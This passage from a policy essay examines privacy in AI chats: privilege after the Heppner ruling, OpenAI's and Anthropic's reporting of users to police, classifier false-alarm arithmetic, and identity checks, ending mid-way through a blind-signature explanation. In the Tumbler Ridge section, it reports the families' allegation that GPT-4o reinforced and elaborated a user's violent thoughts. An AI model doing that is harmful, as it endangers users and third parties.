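Curl and Kshirsagar object mainly to the weight Rakoff put on Anthropic's terms. Lawyers store privileged documents with Google and Microsoft, whose terms the two consider similar, and courts do not treat this as a waiver so long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep the documents confidential. In related disputes, judges have asked what users reasonably expected. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee did not waive privilege by opening her personal email on a work computer, despite her employer's monitoring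 policy. In 2024 the federal appeals court above Rakoff's held that Google's terms did not eliminate a user's expectation that his emails would be private from the government. Curl and Kshirsagar also find Rakoff inconsistent because he treats Claude as software when considering whether it could have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as a third party to whom Heppner disclosed information when considering confidentiality.

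They worry most about clients without much money. A client who needs a translator to talk to a lawyer can hire a human for $50 to $150 an hour and keep attorney-client privilege, but one who uses a chatbot instead may lose it because of terms few people read. Work product protection won't always help, since it covers only preparation for litigation. Someone asking a lawyer about a contract or a tax bill has only attorney-client privilege to rely on.

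The law firm DLA Piper (2026) defends the ruling by reading it narrowly, as "a more pedestrian proposition" about documents that a non-lawyer prepared with a public tool whose terms disclaimed privacy. On this reading, a court might well rule differently if someone used a business account with stricter terms. Rakoff himself argues that courts should construe privilege narrowly because it hides relevant evidence. This argument deserves more weight than his critics give it, since investors who may have lost $150 million also have an interest in the evidence.

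The narrow reading fits the case better than it fits Rakoff's opinion, which includes a footnote on waiver that he did not need to reach the result. That footnote would apply to a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot to have it translated. A later court might protect her, but she would be unwise to count on it.

### The same case with a local model

If Heppner had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, typed the same prompts and saved the same 31 reports, the FBI would still have found them with the same warrant.

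Most of Rakoff's analysis would also apply to a local model. A downloaded model, like Claude, is not a lawyer. Heppner would still have acted without his lawyers' direction, so his work-product claim would still fail on Rakoff's view of the doctrine.

Running the model locally would change the confidentiality part of the analysis. Heppner would not have agreed to let any company store or disclose his prompts, and no third party would have received them. The footnote would not apply either, because repeating his lawyers' advice to a program on his own computer would not disclose it to anyone. At a minimum, he could have asked the court to redact the passages containing that advice.

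Heppner might even have won on more than that. Rakoff distinguished the 31 documents from confidential notes that a client prepares to share with a lawyer, because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party". Rakoff cited *United States v. DeFonte*, a 2006 decision in which the appeals court thought that a client's outline of what to discuss with her lawyer could be privileged. With a local model, there would have been no third party, and Heppner could have argued that he was using software to make notes for his lawyers, which he then gave them.

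Curl and Kshirsagar are more pessimistic. They think Heppner would probably still have lost if he had written the same material on a legal pad and the FBI had taken it from his desk before he handed it over. Prosecutors could also argue that half of each exchange came from a machine and was never the client's own communication. But *DeFonte* gives him a respectable argument. If he had used a local model, he could at least have contested what the documents were for, but he lost on confidentiality before he got that far.

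An instruction from his lawyers to use an AI tool might have helped Heppner as much as running a model on his own laptop. He could have argued that the tool was working as their agent, and he would have had a better claim to work product protection. He would still have had to deal with Anthropic's terms, so the safest course would have been to use a private tool on his lawyers' instructions.

Litigants without a lawyer have less to gain on privilege from a local model, since *Warner* and *Morgan* already protect their hosted chats from the other side. But a local model would have spared Recchio the subpoena to OpenAI. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both parties from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless a contract stops the provider from training on them, limits disclosure to what the service requires, and guarantees deletion on request. She recognized that this ruled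 out most, if not all, of the cheap mainstream tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A free model on an ordinary laptop might solve that problem. It would meet the purpose of her order, but it is less clear that it would meet the wording, which calls for a contract with a provider, so a careful litigant would ask the court first.

Using a local model doesn't change an expert's duty to disclose prompts. A program that saves no history could make things worse for the expert, who may later have to produce a record that doesn't exist.

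### Lawyers, clinicians and journalists

*Heppner* involved a client who disclosed his own confidential information. For professionals who hold other people's confidential information, the need for a local model depends on the source of their duty of confidentiality.

For lawyers, a good contract with the vendor is normally enough, and Dominguez Braswell's conditions are a sensible checklist for it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R allows lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it, including investigating the vendor. Curl and Kshirsagar note that the association extended this approach to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, from 2024. It says a lawyer should find out what a provider does with prompts before entering client information. If the tool learns from what users type, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent,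 and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. These opinions are advisory, and state bars set the binding rules.

Court orders can be stricter, and some use confusing terms. In March 2026 a federal court in Kansas barred the parties in a chemicals case from putting any discovery material into "open" AI tools but allowed "closed" ones. In November 2025 a British immigration tribunal warned lawyers that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. It considered Microsoft Copilot safe. ChatGPT is not open source, and typing a letter into it does not publish the letter. Copilot is also a hosted service, so the tribunal evidently did not think that lawyers must process everything on their own computers. An open-weight model running on a law firm's own computer is about as closed as a tool can be, but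 the tribunal might misunderstand a lawyer who described it as "open".

American clinicians need a particular kind of contract. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or doctor covered by the law must sign a business associate agreement with a company before it handles identifiable patient records for them. The company agrees to limits on how it uses the records, to security measures, and to reporting breaches. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary consumer account has no such agreement and is probably breaking the law, however good the provider's security may be. With an agreement in place, she can use a hosted model. If she runs the model locally, she needs no agreement with a provider, but HIPAA's security requirements still apply to her own machine, and an unencrypted laptop that someone leaves in a taxi could be a worse breach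 than anything at OpenAI. (Who should hold the logs when hospitals and law firms use hosted models is a separate question.)

HIPAA protects the doctor's records rather than the subject matter itself. If the woman in the earlier example tells her doctor how her husband broke her wrist, HIPAA covers the doctor's notes, but it doesn't cover the same account typed into a consumer chatbot.

Journalists have the strongest case for local processing. Their duty of confidentiality rests on a promise to a source, and a contract with an AI provider can't protect that promise from the government. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury. Most states have shield laws that give reporters some right to protect sources, but Congress has never passed one. When a newspaper itself receives a demand, its lawyers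 can at least fight it, as the Times did successfully over its staff's AI logs.

The government can also seek a newspaper's records from its service provider. In January 2021 the Justice Department obtained a secret court order for the email logs of four Times reporters from Google, which ran the paper's email. Google resisted and pressed for permission to tell the Times, as its contract with the paper required. The government eventually allowed it to tell a few of the paper's lawyers, under a gag order that kept the news from the reporters until June. The contract gained the Times some delay and a chance to object, which is not enough protection for a source who could lose a job or go to prison.

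A reporter can reasonably use a business account to summarize a press conference. When notes could identify a confidential source, only local processing avoids involving a provider that the government might approach, though the reporter's own equipment is then the obvious target. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and laptops.

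## Tumbler Ridge and the Florida arrest: when providers report users to the police

In the cases so far, outsiders obtained chats by demanding them or by seizing the device that held them. Providers also report users to the police on their own initiative. In 2025 OpenAI chose not to report a user it had banned, who went on to kill eight people. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly contacted the police about a woman who used Claude "like a diary", and she now faces a felony charge.

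### Two flagged accounts

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. People who later sued the company say the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Employees then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, the law firm representing victims' families, cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees took part and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.

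Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to notice. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account after her name became public, and told the police about it.

The public still doesn't know how alarming the shooter's chats were. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province asked for them and OpenAI refused.

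At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she mentioned a new gun and a "last chance", according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and sent them to human reviewers, who told the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a diary.

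She faces up to 15 years in prison, and booking records list a $10,000 bond, according to International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, reports that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. Press coverage seems to have stopped in early October, so it isn't clear how she pleaded. Anthropic had not commented by then, so the account of what its systems and staff did comes entirely from investigators.

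In both cases software flagged an account and people read it. They reached opposite decisions, perhaps because the Florida woman had named a target and claimed to have a gun. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI over its silence, filed five days before her first message, may also have mattered. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) suggests that Anthropic won't be "taking any chances" with potential threats. That is a guess about motive, but a reviewer who followed the news had good reason to err on the side of calling the police.

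### OpenAI's old and new thresholds

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" in Van Rootselaar's account. The threshold was high enough that someone could write at length about shooting people without meeting it if they never mentioned a place or a date.

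O'Leary called the new criteria "more flexible". OpenAI may now refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help it assess difficult cases. She wrote that under this protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025, but she did not explain what evidence is now enough. In April OpenAI still publicly described its standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it has kept most of the old wording while requiring less evidence.

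O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting. If OpenAI was already using the looser criteria by then, it might have caught the case by reviewing accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary did not mention doing this.

She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, so that referrals reach the right people quickly, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags violence. Her last promise, to get better at catching banned users who come back, may be the hardest to keep without asking for identification, since anyone can sign up again with a new email address.

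### Pressure to report more

The parents of a girl wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI in March 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026). Seven more suits followed in April, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Another thirty followed in early September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province wants money for recovery efforts and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting.

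The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that its leaders overruled them. The September complaints blame Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose team handles public relations. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, firmly denying that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part. In the quoted remarks, Kwon doesn't address whether investigators recommended a call. No court has tested these claims.

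British Columbia claims in its filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what the police found and what the law let them do. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

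Florida sued OpenAI in June. Attorney General James Uthmeier said the company should alert police when users seek information about committing illegal and violent acts, WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. That standard is much broader than OpenAI's and would cover many crime novelists. But the state's legal claims include deceptive business practices and the collection of children's data, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), so Florida could win without a court deciding when a provider must call the police. In a separate criminal investigation, into a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on reporting crime, Fortune (2026) reports.

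Within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian politicians were considering tougher reporting rules. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) objected that the government's previous online safety bill, which died in 2025, had deliberately exempted private messages. The bill also did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for the sexual abuse of children. Geist thinks a prompt deserves the same protection as a text message or a search query because only the provider receives it. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

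The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It would require larger chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful answers and to have emergency measures for crises. rdnewsNOW (2026) reports that these measures would cover violence as well as self-harm. According to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the bill would require operators to publish their policies and internal statistics, but would not itself require them to report incidents. Whether "emergency measures" include calling the police may depend on regulations that, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), did not yet exist in June.

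Critics expect the bill to increase reporting anyway. The Epoch Times commentary *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue give companies "every incentive" to monitor chats and disclose them to police. Providers have that incentive even without the bill, because a company faces dozens of lawsuits if it fails to report a user who later kills people, but probably only a few days of bad press if it reports a harmless one.

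### How many alarms would be false?

Real threats are very rare among chats, so even an excellent safety classifier will mostly flag innocent people. The following numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose a provider handles one billion chats, and one in a million contains a real threat. That makes 1,000 real threats. A classifier that catches 99% of them finds 990 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent chats, it raises 999,999 false alarms. The chance that a flagged chat is a real threat is

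990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in a thousand.

A higher catch rate would barely help, because there are only ten more threats to find. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% would help much more, reducing false alarms to about 10,000, or ten for each real threat. But the easiest way to reach that rate is to flag only blatant messages, and the classifier would then miss more people who express themselves vaguely, as Van Rootselaar may have done.

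This is why providers have people review what the software flags before they report a user to the police. A reviewer can read the rest of the conversation and see, for example, that the user is writing a screenplay. Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms and pass on 90% of the real threats.

| | Real threats | Innocent chats |
|---|---|---|
| Provider handles | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
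| Classifier flags | 990 | 999,999 |
| Reviewers refer to police | 891 | about 10,000 |

The police would now receive nearly 11,000 referrals, of which about one in twelve is real. Reviewers would have to dismiss more than 99.9% of the false alarms for half of the referrals to be real.

Reviewing a million flagged chats at three minutes each would take about 50,000 hours. If the billion chats arrive in a week, which is plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, the provider would need about 1,250 full-time reviewers. About a million of the chats they read would be innocent, and a disproportionate number of those would come from people describing abuse, suicidal thoughts or revenge fantasies, such as the woman from the earlier example if she wrote that she sometimes wished her husband dead.

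Human review can also fail in the other direction. In June 2025, OpenAI's classifier correctly flagged the account, and the mistake came after people had read it.

The real rates may be much better or worse than these, but outsiders can't check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many users it refers to the police on its own initiative, and Christakis found that error rates are also hidden. Anthropic's report on government requests lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement for the second half of 2025, but it leaves out the company's own referrals, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). O'Leary's letter includes a commitment to keep working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but no date or promise of numbers.

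Even with full figures, it would be hard to say which alarms were false. A conviction in the Florida case, for example, might not show whether the woman intended to act, because the law she allegedly broke punishes making a written threat whether or not the writer intends to carry it out.

### Police without a warrant

Civil libertarians object first that providers are doing police work without the limits that bind the police. No judge would have let deputies in Lee County read everyone's Claude chats to look for threats, but Anthropic can scan them because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), police generally don't need a warrant to look at what a private party has already searched and handed over.

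This creates a problem for people who want mandatory reporting laws, such as Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator who told NPR that they are necessary. If the government forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. American law on child sexual abuse material avoids this by requiring providers to report what they find but not to look for it. A similar law for violent threats would be easier to defend in court than one that required searches, but it would give a provider that dislikes reporting a reason to stop looking.

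The second objection is that a visit from the police can itself do harm. Defending its old threshold, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers who turn up unannounced could cause a young person "distress". The families' lawyers treat this as an excuse, and it does sound weak next to eight deaths. But a police visit can also be fatal. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellness check. A visit is more dangerous than most when the referral describes the person as armed and violent.

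Criminal charges are another risk. WINK News reporter Céline McArthur (2022) found that police had used the same Florida law to arrest at least two dozen children in Lee County since the start of 2020. If there are around ten innocent people for every dangerous one, as in the illustration, the consequences of a referral depend heavily on how readily the local sheriff arrests people.

Third, people who fear a report may stop confiding in chatbots when they most need to talk to someone. Whether people do hold back when they know they are watched is a separate question. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR he worries that overly strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, opposes a law that only requires companies to monitor private conversations and report them.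 It would rather regulate how companies design chatbots.

### The comparison with therapists

Supporters of reporting can reply that society already accepts it in psychotherapy, which is far more confidential. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist did not name her to anyone who could warn her, but he told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Two months later Poddar killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

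Many American states impose a similar duty, while others only permit therapists to break confidence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that even lawyer-client privilege gives way to a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. If a lawyer may disclose what a client said in that situation, it is hard to argue that OpenAI must not disclose what a user wrote.

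But the comparison supports a narrower duty than the one Uthmeier has in mind. A therapist has met the patient and can ask whether he means a threat, while a reviewer reading a stranger's chat cannot. Therapists also don't have to search a billion conversations for threats. A good therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session, whereas chatbot users have to find them in a privacy policy. Providers could easily fix this with a plain notice on the screen.

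The duty may not work well even for therapists. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients say less or therapists avoid dangerous patients. This is only one study, and many things affect homicide rates, but it makes the third objection harder to dismiss.

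*Tarasoff* also complicates British Columbia's claim about the telephone call, since the psychologist made one and it didn't save her.

On balance, the therapist rules justify reporting a specific, serious threat once a trained person has found it, but they offer less justification for the scanning that finds it. Legal scholar Emily Laidlaw, in remarks carried by radio station 620 CKRM, said any Canadian reporting law would have to be narrow, and its standard probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. If she is right, such a law might not have changed the decision in June 2025.

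### If they had used a local model

If Van Rootselaar had used a local model, there would have been no flag, no ban and no argument among OpenAI's staff. The shooting would probably still have happened, since none of those things prevented it. But OpenAI would not have had the opportunity to call the police, which it now says it would take.

If she had used a local model, the families would have had no provider to sue for staying silent, and investigators would have had only what she left on her own devices. The families also argue that GPT-4o, the model she used, was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. A local model with the same tendency could have done as much damage, and nobody would have been in a position to notice.

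If the Florida woman had used a locally run model instead of Claude, she would almost certainly not have been arrested. A local model would have been much closer to the diary she apparently thought she was keeping.

She might not even have committed a crime. The Florida law applies to a threat sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", and nobody else can view a chat on a laptop with the Wi-Fi off. Her lawyer could argue that a message to Claude doesn't qualify either, because Claude isn't a person. But prosecutors can answer that Anthropic's reviewers read it, in which case the monitoring that exposed the threat also helped make it a crime.

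Using a local model would have spared her an arrest and a possible prison sentence over what may have been only venting, but the deputies would have had no warning if she was serious.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for what she had written. The ban gave her a strong reason to switch to an unmonitored model, but she opened another ChatGPT account instead. Civil libertarians often predict that monitoring will drive dangerous people to such models, and her choice doesn't fit that prediction.

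## Identity checks on Claude and ChatGPT users

Identity verification ties an account to a real person or organization, usually with a government document and a selfie. This makes it harder for banned users to come back, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users to verify their identity. They also use these checks to identify minors, enforce limits on where they offer their models, and decide who may use a model for hacking research.

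### Who has to show what

Anthropic began checking some Claude users' identities in April 2026. Its privacy policy of 8 July 2026 added a category called "Verification Data". This includes an image of the user's identity document, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the user's face, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to match the face to the document. The policy says Anthropic may ask for this data "in certain circumstances", and Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that the policy doesn't specify them.

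Anthropic's other statements are not entirely consistent. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said the checks apply to a "small subset of users" whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes broader checks, which users may see when they try to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks".

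The checks also help Anthropic enforce its geographical limits. A check can follow a login from a country where the company doesn't offer Claude, such as China, or signs that someone is reselling access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). In October 2026, Russians living abroad complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded their passports. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

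It isn't clear that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's rules refer to location and company ownership, not citizenship, and some people passed the same check with Chinese passports. But a provider learns much more from a passport than whether its holder is a real adult, and a user can't share one fact on it without sharing the rest.

OpenAI relies more on estimates. Since January 2026, software has estimated whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day when the user is active. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. If the software estimates that a user is under 18, or can't determine whether they are, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual role play and some other content.

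Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can remove these limits by taking a live selfie, uploading an identity document or, in some cases, both. They can also ignore the request and keep using the restricted version. OpenAI gives no error rate in either document, so it is hard to say how many adults face this choice. Verifying also stops OpenAI from running age prediction on the account. Some users will find a selfie less intrusive than software that studies their habits, but it is odd that they must give OpenAI one kind of personal data to stop it from analyzing another.

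Developers face stricter checks. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations to verify themselves before using its most advanced models through its API. Verification requires a government ID from a supported country, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). One complaint in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, is that an ID can verify only one organization every 90 days.

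Security researchers face stricter identity checks. In an example published by OpenAI, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write a working attack on a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The system flags the chat and suggests joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program whose applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer screening. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

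### Who keeps the documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, but on different terms.

For ChatGPT age checks, Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. For Claude, Persona also holds the images, but Anthropic's staff can open them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its own systems. This makes the images harder to steal from Anthropic, but the company can still see the user's name.

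Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its help page doesn't state the period. The section for Korean residents in the September 2026 version of its privacy policy mentions three years for data sent to Persona, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. Persona may not delete other people's data any sooner.

Anthropic's privacy policy doesn't fully match the promises on its help page. Anthropic says there that it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, and shares it outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only when the law requires. But the policy also lists verification data among the information Anthropic uses to investigate abuse, crime and security problems, and its disclosure rules cover personal data generally. Users who want the stricter terms probably shouldn't rely on the help page alone.

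OpenAI's check on organizations may involve longer storage than its age check. Another forum post, *We need to talk about org verification*, quotes terms under which Persona destroys face scans when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with the company. The writer also found that Persona's software lets corporate clients retrieve a person's ID, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI does so.

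In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced that intruders had reached data held by an outside company that handled its customer support. The intruders may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age, as an adult might after ChatGPT mistakes her for a teenager.

The number of images a thief could steal depends heavily on how long a company keeps them. Suppose 1,000 people verify their identity every day. A thief who breaks in will find about 7,000 images if the company deletes each one after seven days, and about 1.1 million if it keeps them for three years.

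Persona was not involved in the Discord breach, but The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files were accessible on a US government-authorized system connected with the company. Nobody has fully described how sensitive the files were. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected, largely because Peter Thiel's venture firm had invested in it. Persona's chief operating officer replied that Thiel has no role in running the company. How long Persona keeps passports seems more worrying than who has invested in it.

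### Did Anthropic drop a subpoena requirement?

The July policy also added the disclosure clause described earlier. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short news summary, wrongly claims that the company replaced a formal subpoena requirement with a "good faith belief" standard. Such a change would be a serious loss for users, especially alongside passport checks.

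The January 2026 clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces beside the new one, contained no subpoena requirement. It allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data to government authorities "as required by law", which a user might have read as a promise to wait for legal process. But the next sentence allowed disclosure to third parties whenever Anthropic determined it was necessary to protect someone's health or safety, or when the law otherwise permitted it. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already had the wording on health and safety.

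The new clause widens Anthropic's options in some ways. It names law enforcement and adds serious harm to property and "other illegal activity" as reasons to disclose, but it drops the catch-all for anything the law permits. Anthropic's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, describes the change as adding "clarity" about sharing data with third parties and doesn't mention the police. Users had reason to want a plainer warning, even though they weren't losing an existing protection.

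### What a name adds to a chat log

Suppose the woman from the earlier example opens a second ChatGPT account under a made-up name to keep her questions about leaving her husband separate from her recipes and work emails. OpenAI may still suspect that both accounts belong to the same person, because she logs in to them from the same laptop or internet connection.

*Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян* (Antipov, 2026) reports speculation by the Russian company MWS AI about small clues Anthropic might use to recognize banned users who return. A VPN, which hides a user's location, might fail for a moment and expose the real IP address. The user might also re-upload files that contain an employer's name or a tax number. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic uses the content of chats this way.

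If the woman has to show the same passport for both accounts, the provider knows that both are hers and can connect everything she has written under either name, including chats she deliberately kept apart.

Identity checks also attach a legal name to the record. A detective who has a chat from an account registered to a throwaway email address must usually make further requests to identify the user, perhaps to the email company and then to the internet provider. A verified account lets the detective skip those steps. A provider that received a warrant for everyone who had typed a certain phrase could hand over names instead of email addresses.

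Identity checks take less privacy from paying customers, whose card details often reveal their names already. ChatGPT's age check also reveals less than Claude's identity check, since a date of birth alone rarely identifies anyone. People who use a free account under a pseudonym because they have a reason to hide their identity have the most to lose.

A verified name can also be wrong. According to Antipov, intermediaries now sell help with passing Claude's checks. An MWS AI manager roughly estimates, based partly on social media posts, that fewer than 5% of users in Russia who received a verification request had passed it. If someone buys an account verified with a stranger's passport and then threatens to kill a neighbor, the police may visit the stranger.

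### Reasons to let people stay anonymous

American law has long protected anonymous speech and reading. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Thirty years earlier, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist literature from abroad. The justices thought many people would go without the literature rather than put their names on such a request.

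A Colorado case from 2002 comes closer to the current dispute. Police found two books about making illegal drugs near a methamphetamine lab, along with an empty envelope from the Tattered Cover bookstore in Denver. They wanted the store to reveal what it had mailed in the envelope. The state's supreme court ruled against the police, reasoning that readers would avoid controversial books if the police could easily find out who had bought them. It later emerged that the envelope had contained a book about Japanese characters.

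These rulings restrict only the government, so they do not stop Anthropic from asking for a passport, just as they do not stop a bookstore from refusing to serve customers who won't give their names. They would matter if a legislature required the checks, though perhaps less than civil libertarians hope. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. But a law requiring identification for all chatbot questions would be much harder to defend, because it would cover far more speech that both adults and children have a right to read.

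Some people who are willing to verify their identity can't. Anthropic rejects expired documents, temporary paper IDs, student cards and digital driver's licenses. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others own a passport but can't get to it. Abusive husbands sometimes hide their wives' documents, so the woman in the example could lose access to Claude because of the abuse she needs help with. OpenAI's selfie option is better for people in her position, at least in countries where a selfie is enough.

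The case for anonymity is weaker when someone wants a model to do something dangerous. A person who asks for a working attack on a website wants more than information to read, and third parties could suffer if OpenAI trusts the wrong applicant, so it is reasonable to ask who that person is. That doesn't justify identifying everyone who asks about a rash or a divorce, and a provider can limit its checks to the few capabilities that need them.

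### Checks on people who rent computers

Someone whose laptop is too weak to run a large open-weight model can rent a more powerful machine from a cloud company. Governments have considered identity checks for these cloud customers too.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large models. The department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to collect details such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to keep them for two years after the account closed.

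The draft applied only to foreigners, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information. The department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in effect, but the rule appears to have remained a draft.

The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a narrower scheme in 2023 that would apply only to customers who buy enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. There are few such customers and most are companies, so the loss of privacy would be small. The 2024 draft would have covered far more customers, including a foreign student renting a single processor for an afternoon.

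### Proving a fact without giving a name

Most of these checks collect more information than they need. To apply its rules for minors, OpenAI only has to know whether a user is at least 18, not her birthday. An age check could use an anonymous credential, which lets a person prove one fact without revealing who she is. The cryptographer David Chaum worked out the basic technique, the blind signature, in the early 1980s.

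1. The woman shows her passport once to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office, which confirms that she is over 18.
2. Her phone picks a long random number, the token, and disguises it with a second random number. This is called blinding.
3. The issuer signs the blinded token with a secret key that it uses only for adults. It can't see the token underneath.
4. Her phone removes the disguise. The issuer's signature still works for the original token.
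5. She sends the token and the signature to the chatbot's provider, which checks the signature with the issuer's public key. The provider then marks the token as used, so that nobody can spend it twice.

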